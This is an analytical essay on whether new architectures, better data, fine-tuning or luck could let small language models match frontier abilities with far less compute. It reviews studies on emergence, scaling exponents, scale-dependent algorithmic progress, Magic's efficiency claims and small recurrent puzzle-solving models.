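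Du and colleagues evaluated three models on twelve tests. On eight of them, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school maths problems in English and in Chinese. The three models' scores fell on one curve when plotted against loss, but on separate curves for most tests when plotted against compute. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these scored close to chance on those four tests.

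This is good news for anyone who hopes to do more with less compute. Call the critical loss η. Under the earlier scaling law, L(C) = E + A / C^α, a model reaches it when

C = (A / (η − E))^(1/α)

With the earlier exponent of 0.05, a method that divides A by 1.26 makes the ability appear at about a hundredth of the compute. The formula applies however a developer lowers the loss, so a better architecture, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or cleaner text could all have this effect.

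The same exponent also makes the argument fragile. Suppose a new architecture needs less compute to reach a given loss, but its abilities appear at a slightly lower loss than a transformer's. If the critical loss is 1.1 times closer to the floor, the ability takes 6.7 times more compute. If it is 1.26 times closer, the hundredfold saving is gone. So it matters a great deal whether equal loss means equal ability to within a few per cent, and nobody knows whether it does across architectures. Du and colleagues tested only transformers. They checked their result against two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but the data for those families could not show whether the jumps occur at the same loss. Tay and colleagues, whom they cite, found that models with different architectures could have the same loss and still perform differently after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues also list different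 architectures and distillation as cases where the link between loss and ability might not hold.

Training data can change the loss at which an ability appears, even when the architecture stays the same. Snell and colleagues compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, which differ only in their training text. They measured the loss of both on the same outside collection of web text. At equal loss, the V2 models scored above chance on MMLU and on a test of common sense, while the V1 models still scored at chance.

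Elhady and colleagues (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, found a starker case. They further trained one copy of Llama 2, a mostly English model with 7 billion parameters, on only Basque and another on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text. But on multiple-choice tests in Basque, the copy trained with some English jumped by eight points early in training, while the Basque-only copy showed no such jump. The Basque-only copy had almost completely lost the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which the tests rely on and the Basque text hardly exercised. Including English in just the first tenth of training prevented this loss, as did averaging the model's parameters over time so that they changed less abruptly.

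Loss is therefore a good guide to a model's abilities within one family of models trained on one kind of text. It is much weaker evidence about a new architecture, so a developer who reports reaching GPT-3's loss with a hundredth of the compute should still test whether the model can do what GPT-3 could. Du and colleagues have shown that low loss correlates with new abilities, and Berti and colleagues suspect that the two share a cause inside the network.

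### Luck and targeted training

Two models with the same size, data and architecture can also differ by chance. A random seed (an arbitrary number) sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Large models are so expensive that developers usually train only one per size, so each point on a published curve usually shows the result of a single seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Every model failed at the smallest size. At three layers, the models suddenly split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that couldn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded then rose gradually with size. Success became the most common result only at a larger size, and a researcher training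 one model per size would probably have placed the threshold there. The two groups also appeared in the loss on the longer sums, so the scoring method didn't create them.

Researchers in one study couldn't afford to train hundreds of large models, so they used Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters. They erased its last attention layer and output layer, then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the copies scored close to zero on MMLU because they didn't give valid answers. With 10%, the copies split into two groups. Above 20%, all 80 scored at or above the level of guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with 10%. Increasing the share of exam questions had the same effect as tripling the model's size, though the models were mostly learning to answer in the right format.

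If this holds for more impressive abilities, some reported thresholds are too high, and a developer could get below them by trying repeatedly. Suppose a small training run uses a hundredth of the compute of a large one and succeeds one time in ten. A success would then take ten attempts on average, or a tenth of the compute of the large run. Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't show whether such odds are realistic at the frontier, since they used tiny models and partly erased ones. They also found a minimum depth, since one-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they were trained on.

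A more dependable way to move the threshold is to train on the task itself. Snell and colleagues took saved copies of OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on MMLU, school maths and two other tests. The copies still showed a flat stretch and then a rise, but the rise began at a higher loss, so weaker models could now do the task. More fine-tuning data moved it further. They described the shift with a formula:

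E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears (not the floor E from before), D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and c are constants fitted to the data. Snell and colleagues extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to predict when an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, would rise above chance. On MMLU, the prediction worked with models that had used about 10^22 FLOP, while the first OpenLLaMA model to beat chance had used about 5 × 10^22. That second number falls in the 66-fold gap between the two Chinchilla models that Wei and colleagues tested, so the published threshold for MMLU was too high. On the other tests, the first model to beat chance had used two to four times as much compute as the models needed for the prediction. These factors measure how early the prediction works, and fine-tuning may be able to move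 the threshold further than that.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning has this effect. Snell and colleagues suggest that it might speed up a change already under way in the model, or bring out an ability the model had but didn't use. Either way, the result supports the catch-up claim more than the other two, because fine-tuning requires examples of the ability. Snell and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with limited data, often fails to make a model more capable in general.

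### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory that explains why the loss falls smoothly while abilities appear suddenly, and it gives a rough idea of what a hundredfold saving would require. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. One piece might be a fact, another the method for adding numbers. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th most useful piece helps with a share of the text proportional to

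k^−(1+α)

This is a power law, like the one that describes word frequencies. If α is 0.083, the thousandth piece comes up about 1,800 times less often than the first. A model that has learned the first n pieces still makes errors wherever it needs one of the rest. Michaud and colleagues add up those errors and find that the loss above the floor is proportional to n^−α. Each new ability is learned all at once, but there are so many of them that the average loss appears to fall smoothly.

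"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an artificial example in which a small network had to learn 500 puzzles. Each puzzle was to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones, and some puzzles came up much more often than others. The network learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while its overall loss followed a smooth power law.

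The theory also describes how much compute learning takes. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, a model needs parameters proportional to n to hold n pieces. If the time to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency, the model needs training time proportional to n^(1+α) to reach the n-th piece. Compute is parameters multiplied by training time, so it grows as n^(2+α). Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for parameters in the Pythia models. If α has that value, a model with a hundredth of the compute learns about a ninth as many pieces, but its loss above the floor is only about 20% higher. Two models with modestly different losses can therefore differ greatly in what they have learned and can do.

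On this account, a new method could save compute by storing each piece in fewer parameters, learning each piece from fewer examples, or changing the data so that a wanted piece comes up more often. A method that needed a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the examples would learn everything the old method learned with a hundredth of the compute. Changing the data makes the model learn the wanted piece earlier and needs no new architecture, which would explain why fine-tuning and extra exam questions work so well. It can't make a model general, though, because the model then learns other pieces later.

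Michaud and colleagues present their evidence for the theory from language models as tentative. The loss on some words in Pythia's test text dropped at one particular model size, but on most words it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a word of the second kind takes several pieces of knowledge, which is plausible but makes the theory hard to refute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training time, so models usually improve faster with training than the theory implies.

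A more basic assumption is that each piece needs its own examples. Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm would violate this assumption by working out skills for itself, as humans plainly do to some extent. The theory describes how today's networks learn, so it can't rule out a network that learns differently.

### Too few layers

Some tasks are impossible for a network below a certain size, however well it is trained. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer every position can gather information from other positions. If a chain of reasoning is too long for the number of layers, the transformer can't complete it in one pass.

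Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied chains such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" To answer at once, the model has to follow every link from c back to 3. Muşat assumed that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then copies everything there. Under these assumptions, the stretch of the chain that the last position has information about can at most triple with each layer, so a chain of D links needs at least log₃(2D) layers. Muşat considers this a very strong argument against the idea that emergence is a mirage, since a model with fewer layers can't do the task no matter how it is scored.

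The limit is a very mild obstacle to small models. Following five links requires three layers. The smallest models that Du and colleagues trained, with 300 million parameters, have 12 layers, which in principle is enough to follow more than 250,000 links. Muşat notes that real models need more layers than the minimum, but a model could have well over three layers and still be much shallower than a large model, which has dozens. A model can also avoid the problem by writing down intermediate results, so that it follows only a few links at a time. A recurrent-depth model, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, gets more depth without more parameters. Both methods use extra compute when the model runs.

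Muşat found a much more serious obstacle, which is training that doesn't reward the first steps towards a solution. He trained 64 transformers, with one to eight layers, to name only the last item in a chain of three links, and all of them failed even though they had plenty of layers. When he instead trained them to name every item along the way, models with enough layers learned chains of five links, always mastering the earlier links before the later ones. Ordinary text happens to supply such intermediate steps because it contains easy problems alongside hard ones, and this may be one reason more text helps. A developer who supplied the steps deliberately might need much less text.

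Work by Yang and colleagues (2025), described by Berti and colleagues, gives a similar hint. Yang's team found internal mechanisms for handling abstract symbols in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but not in any of the four versions of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion. The step from 1.5 to 2 billion is too small to explain this convincingly, and the newer models also benefited from years of improvements in training.

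### Too little room for facts

Storage is a harder limit. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or about 250 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. A new architecture could store facts more densely, but if each parameter takes up 16 bits, it can't hold more than 16 bits of knowledge, so the improvement could be at most a factor of eight.

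Compression experiments suggest that today's models waste much of their space. Ma and colleagues (2026), as described by Berti and colleagues, combined several techniques to shrink trained models to about a tenth of their size with almost no loss in performance. That reduces 16 bits per parameter to 1.6, close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated. A compressed Llama 2 model that started with 7 billion parameters also beat a model of similar size that had been small from the start, by 55 to 45 on a science test. Compression saves memory but not training compute, because someone has to train the large model first.

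Small models may also store common patterns at the expense of rare facts. Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model with limited capacity reduces its loss most by storing whatever comes up most often, so it stores rare facts only when it has room for them as well as the common patterns. By their formula, a model a tenth of the size needs to see a fact slightly more than ten times as often before it starts to store it. The effect appears as a sharp threshold in the loss itself, and it is what people who emphasise the long tail of rare facts would expect.

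The knowledge a model must store sets a minimum number of parameters, but training compute can be much lower than that number suggests. Suppose a general model needs 25 gigabytes of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, it needs 100 billion parameters, and training all of them on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Perfect storage at 16 bits per parameter would cut the parameters to 12.5 billion and the compute to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. To reach a hundredth of the original compute, it would have to fall by another factor of 12.5. A mixture-of-experts model could achieve this by using only 8% of its parameters for each token, if it learned equally well. Alternatively, the model could train on about a twelfth of the text, if that text contained all the facts.

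### What a new architecture could remove

Most of these limits come from current methods. A new architecture could lower the loss faster, learn a skill from fewer examples, store it in fewer parameters or get depth by repeating computation, and no known principle requires close to the compute of today's frontier models. For arithmetic, logic and other skills that follow from a compact set of rules, a hundredfold reduction in compute looks quite possible, though that doesn't mean anyone knows how to achieve it.

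Facts are different because a model can't deduce most of them, however well it learns. Wang and colleagues (2025), as reported by Berti and colleagues, found signs of this difference in the Pythia models. Larger models followed the word patterns in their training text more closely when answering trivia questions, but relied on those patterns less when doing school maths.

A developer can get around the storage limit by letting a model look things up, but whether that counts as the same ability depends on the test. A billion-parameter model that can look things up could be an excellent assistant to a lawyer and still fail a closed-book exam that GPT-3 would pass. The generality claim is therefore much easier to defend for a model that has a search engine, or one that has many parameters but uses only a few at a time, than for a model that stores all its knowledge in 250 megabytes.

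## Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Better methods have already cut the compute that language models need, but estimates of the reduction over roughly the decade before 2023 range from less than 100-fold to more than 20,000-fold. Much of the difference comes from the model sizes researchers considered, because some of the most important improvements cut compute by a far larger factor in large training runs than in small ones.

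### The compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method's result. If the old method takes 10^20 FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one takes 5 × 10^19, the gain is 2. Researchers often report a single number, which assumes that the gain is the same for a tiny model and a frontier model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the gain as a function f of the old method's compute C, so the new method needs C / f(C) to match the old one's result.

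If the efficiency gain f is the same at every scale, one test at any scale is enough to measure it. If f changes with compute, the gain is scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. A gain can also shrink as models grow, and some methods make models worse below a certain size.

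### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of efficiency gains in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted a scaling law in which a model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it does. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version has a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

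At that rate, methods would have improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. In their main formula, progress depends on the year and not on the amount of compute, so the extrapolation holds only if gains are the same at every scale. They also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, which fitted about as well, so the data can't show whether gains depend on scale. They write that their work provides no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

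Selection bias may also make the estimate too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much text to use after they have seen how good their methods are. If those with the best methods use less text, the models trained on the most text will tend to have worse methods. Extra text will then look less useful than it is, and too much of the improvement will be attributed to the passage of time. Ho and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.04 for training text, while controlled experiments found about 0.37. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, Whitfill's first-pass guess is that the rate is about nine times too high.

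If that applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill doesn't claim that it does, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias would be in the opposite direction if the developers with the best methods also used the most text.

### Taking the progress apart

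Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by training the models themselves. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, swapped one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A modern optimiser (AdamW) instead of a basic one (SGD) | 1.67 |
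| A newer way of representing the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the simple formula applied to each value inside the network | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of the training steps | below 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separately tested gains, including the one from switching from older LSTM networks to transformers, gives a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than an original Model T, so the swap would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage. This also makes it harder to reach a hundredfold saving by combining small improvements. Ten methods that each saved a factor of 1.6 would be enough if their gains multiplied, but they probably wouldn't.

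Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better tokenization (1.6-fold) brings the total to about 76-fold for small models. A smaller study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), is consistent with this. It reports a combined 3.5-fold gain from three well-known improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One of the three, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP may be less than 3.5-fold.

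The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, which was 0.089 without them.

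They identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on parameters. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The two methods give similar results at modest scales, but the older one wastes more and more compute as models grow.

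Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes depend on scale and together contribute a factor of about 1,300. Because the factors multiply, this share is measured on a log scale, where it is 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years.

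The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the experiments behind it. By the usual rule, the largest transformer in the study took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860. An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930. The LSTM might also do better with more tuning, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and hardly any time working out how to scale LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers have a bigger advantage on long ones.

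I trust the direction of the result more than the total.

The LSTM's disadvantage nearly quadrupled within the range of the experiments. But the experiments measured loss, and Fogelson, who co-wrote the paper, has stressed in an online comment that the link between loss and performance on real tasks isn't straightforward.

Most of the 3,360-fold gain is also already in use. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. Frontier developers already use transformers, so cutting today's requirements a hundredfold would take a new improvement of that size.

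### What a steeper curve does

The effect of a better exponent takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose an old and a new method have the same floor E and reach the same loss at some compute C0. Above the floor, the old method's loss falls with exponent a and the new one's with a larger exponent b:

old: L = E + A × (C / C0)^(−a)

new: L = E + A × (C′ / C0)^(−b)

The two losses are equal when (C / C0)^a = (C′ / C0)^b. Solving for the new method's compute gives C′ = C0 × (C / C0)^(a/b), and the gain is

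C / C′ = (C / C0)^(1 − a/b)

For the LSTM and the transformer, a/b is about 0.72. The table rounds this to 0.75 and assumes that the curves cross at 10^16 FLOP.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^16 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 | 3 |
| 10^20 | 10^19 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 3 × 10^20 | 32 |
| 10^24 | 10^22 | 100 |
| 10^26 | 3 × 10^23 | 316 |

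This method helps little with tiny models. A result that used to take 10^18 FLOP still takes a third as much, and below 10^16 FLOP the new method is worse than the old one. The compute needed falls by the largest factor for results that used to take the most. A loss that took 10^26 FLOP, which only the richest developers could afford, now takes about as much compute as GPT-3. The scale-dependence of the gains therefore supports the catch-up claim.

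An efficiency gain that grows with scale counts against the small-first claim, because the richest developers can use the new method too. With 10^26 FLOP, they reach a loss that would have taken 2 × 10^29 FLOP with the old method. A steeper curve also makes extra compute more useful. A hundred times more compute divides the loss above the floor by 1.36 with the LSTM's exponent and by 1.53 with the transformer's. The performance effect is therefore stronger than it would be if the gain were the same at every scale.

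The formula also gives a sense of how good Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm would have to be. He guesses that about 2 × 10^22 FLOP could be enough for human-level AI. To match the loss of a model trained with GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute on that budget, with curves that cross at 10^16 FLOP, a new method would need an exponent about 1.7 times the transformer's. The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent by a factor of 1.4. So the required jump is somewhat less than two more steps of that size, which is a lot to ask but not absurd. (Byrnes doesn't expect his algorithm to work by predicting text, so this is only a rough comparison.)

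*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of dependence on scale, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing. Past improvements may favour large runs partly because compute budgets were growing several-fold a year, which gave researchers good reason to keep the methods that worked best at the next size up. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found more methods that suit small runs, so the historical record is weak evidence about whether such methods exist.

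### Whether a new architecture can change the exponent

Some researchers think the exponent relating loss to compute is almost impossible to change. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of today's language models fix it. The loss from too little training is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. The losses from too little width and too little depth are inversely proportional to width and depth. When model size and the amount of training text are best balanced, the loss above its floor is therefore inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute. Liu and Gore argue that other changes to the architecture or data affect only the constant that multiplies this power of compute.

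If Liu and Gore are right, an improved transformer has the same gain at every scale. A hundredfold saving is still possible, but it requires dividing the loss above the floor by 100^(1/6), or about 2.15, at every budget, whereas cutting it by a fifth was enough with an exponent of 0.05. They present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and they allow that a different kind of model could have better exponents. Their laws apply only to large, well-trained models, which may be why Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, rather than a sixth, in tiny ones.

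The most direct evidence against a fixed exponent comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They began training with a fairly shallow transformer, then made it deeper partway through by copying its middle layers, with each copy learning separately from then on. They also rescaled the network's internal state at certain points and added back the output of its early layers. Compared with a standard transformer, the efficiency gain rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20. Copying the layers and modifying the internal state each steepened the curve on their own. Passing the state through the same layers twice did not steepen it further.

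Chen and colleagues then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times more compute than any run in their fit, and its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted. On CORE, a collection of standard tests, it matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, the first model to manage three-digit sums, with about 20 times less compute. The new architecture explains only a small part of this reduction. It needed 1.8 times less compute than their own standard transformer to reach the same loss, and perhaps 3 times less to reach the same test scores. The rest must come from other differences, such as better training text. They call the 20-fold figure indicative because the two models were trained on different data.

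The exponent does seem to change, but only slightly. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold efficiency gain at 10^25 FLOP. If the gain kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100-fold only at about 10^59 FLOP, so a steeper curve helps only if it is much steeper. Such a change is also easy to miss. When they trained one of the new designs with the standard transformer's settings, its better exponent disappeared.

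Mixture-of-experts models may be a more important case. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a constant twofold efficiency gain, but Forethought argues that the gain is larger and grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) used over 300 trained models to predict the gain of different designs, then tested the prediction on a 17.5-billion-parameter model, which was over seven times more efficient than an equivalent ordinary transformer. Another study that Forethought cites estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute at which the sevenfold gain was estimated. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size conflict unless they measured different things.

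Nobody has a comparable curve for reinforcement learning, although it now accounts for many of the gains in ability. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale, because training can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and a small model may never solve a hard problem.

### Better text

Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate the two, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with every combination. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The earliest dataset consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest is a heavily filtered selection from the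 whole web. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had made a similar argument a year earlier, though it also reported signs that changes to architectures and optimisers were starting to matter more. The combined gain is again smaller than the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, while 12.0 times 3.7 is 44. They found that the effects of the two kinds of improvement on test scores roughly add, but that doesn't mean their compute gains multiply.

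The experiment's results are a good guide to small models but not to frontier ones. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn low-quality text as well as good text. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Many improvements to training recipes, by contrast, matter more at large scale, because their main purpose is to stop very large runs from failing. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the much smaller set of Reddit links, probably because the tests are mostly about ordinary English prose.

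So small developers may gain more from data than from architecture, and data is the one major source of progress that seems to favour them. A further hundredfold efficiency gain from filtering alone looks unlikely, though, because most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measured progress by ability instead of loss, but its estimates varied widely and it had too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on scale.

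### Magic's fiftyfold saving

The largest recent saving in compute comes from Magic, a company that develops coding models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports that Magic matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model before post-training, with about 50 times less compute. The run used about half as much compute as GPT-3 and would cost around $0.5 million. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million, and it had a lower loss than every open base model the company tested.

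No single breakthrough explains the result. Magic attributes it to tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, after finding that many tricks that help tiny models don't help big ones. The saving also depends on the text and on the rival model:

| Test text | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Flash | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Saving against Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
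| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 |
| Recent research papers | 24 | 45 | 41 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 72 | 127 | 58 |

On all three kinds of text, the saving is larger against V4 Pro than against V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model. This is consistent with a gain that grows with scale, but two models are too few to establish one, and DeepSeek may have balanced model size and training text differently in each.

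That balance could also explain part of the 50-fold figure. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A developer who cares less about running costs can reach the same loss with less training compute, without a better algorithm.

Magic built the test sets itself from its own code, code bought from other startups, little-cited recent papers and maths solutions written by the model Kimi K3. It removed matching documents from its training data, and the company Fireworks checked the rival models' scores. Magic's choice of training data is a harder problem, because it favoured code and AI research. Its model did worse in fields Magic had given low priority, such as local news, law and facts about notable people. Part of the saving therefore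 comes from these priorities, and it would be smaller for a model that had to be equally good at everything.

The rival models are also not the most efficient available. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times more efficient than Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times more efficient. Compared with those newer models, the 31- to 58-fold savings in the last column shrink to roughly 9- to 23-fold.

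Even so, Magic's largest run used about a thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, and Magic estimates that training an equally capable model with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million. All of these comparisons are based on loss. Magic's recipe differs from DeepSeek's in architecture and data, the two things most likely to change how loss relates to ability, so the catch-up claim still needs to be tested by comparing the models on actual tasks.

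## What small models with new architectures have achieved

Magic's small runs matched much larger ones in loss. Since 2025, other groups have reported small models with unusual architectures that match or beat large ones on actual tests. Most of these small models are recurrent-depth models, which run the same layers many times. The first ones could only solve puzzles. HRM-Text, from May 2026, answers questions in ordinary language, so it is much better evidence about general abilities.

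### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. It has 27 million parameters, about 6,500 times fewer than GPT-3. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe two small transformers that take turns. A fast module works out details, and a slow module keeps track of the overall solution. The idea comes from brain regions that work at different speeds. On a Sudoku, the model works like this:

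1. It converts the 81 cells into lists of numbers. It also keeps two sets of working numbers, the fast state and the slow state.
2. The fast module updates the fast state twice, using the puzzle and both states.
3. The slow module updates the slow state once, using what the fast module has just produced.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3, then reads a complete answer for all 81 cells from the slow state.
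5. It keeps both states and starts again from step 2, for up to 16 rounds.

Each round runs a four-layer module six times, so 16 rounds are equivalent to a 384-layer network. That is more than the minimum depth that long chains of reasoning require. During training, the developers compare the answer with the correct solution after every round and adjust the parameters immediately. They don't trace errors back through earlier rounds, which saves a lot of memory.

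Four months later came a simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network that does both jobs. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times and the answer once, and goes through that cycle three times per round. It has at most 7 million parameters on most of the puzzles, and it did better than HRM on all four tests:

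| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudokus (%) | Large mazes (%) | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 to 7 million | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | 0 | 0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | not reported | not reported | 66.7 | 16.0 |

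ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the easier and harder versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

These scores are impressive for such small networks, but the comparison favors them because they trained only on these puzzles, while the language models had no specific training on them. The small networks also trained on far more puzzles than the advertised "1,000 examples". *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each of the 1,000 Sudoku puzzles appears in 1,000 variants, with the digits swapped or the grid flipped, for a total of about a million training examples.

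A tiny network can also use a surprising amount of compute. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the ARC version for about three days on four H100 chips. At the chips' top speed, that would be about 10^21 FLOP, and the true figure is probably well below that. It is still a lot for 7 million parameters, because the network runs so many times on every example. (GPT-3 used at least 300 times more.)

The networks are so small partly because there was so little training data. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and reduced the repetitions to compensate, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She attributes this to overfitting, meaning the larger network memorised its training puzzles instead of learning how to solve new ones. So a two-layer network's success on Sudoku is very weak evidence of how small a model with broad knowledge could be.

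### Repetition matters more than hierarchy

After HRM attracted enormous attention, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, tested it on puzzles that had never been public. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for the model's size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which it did not consider meaningful progress.

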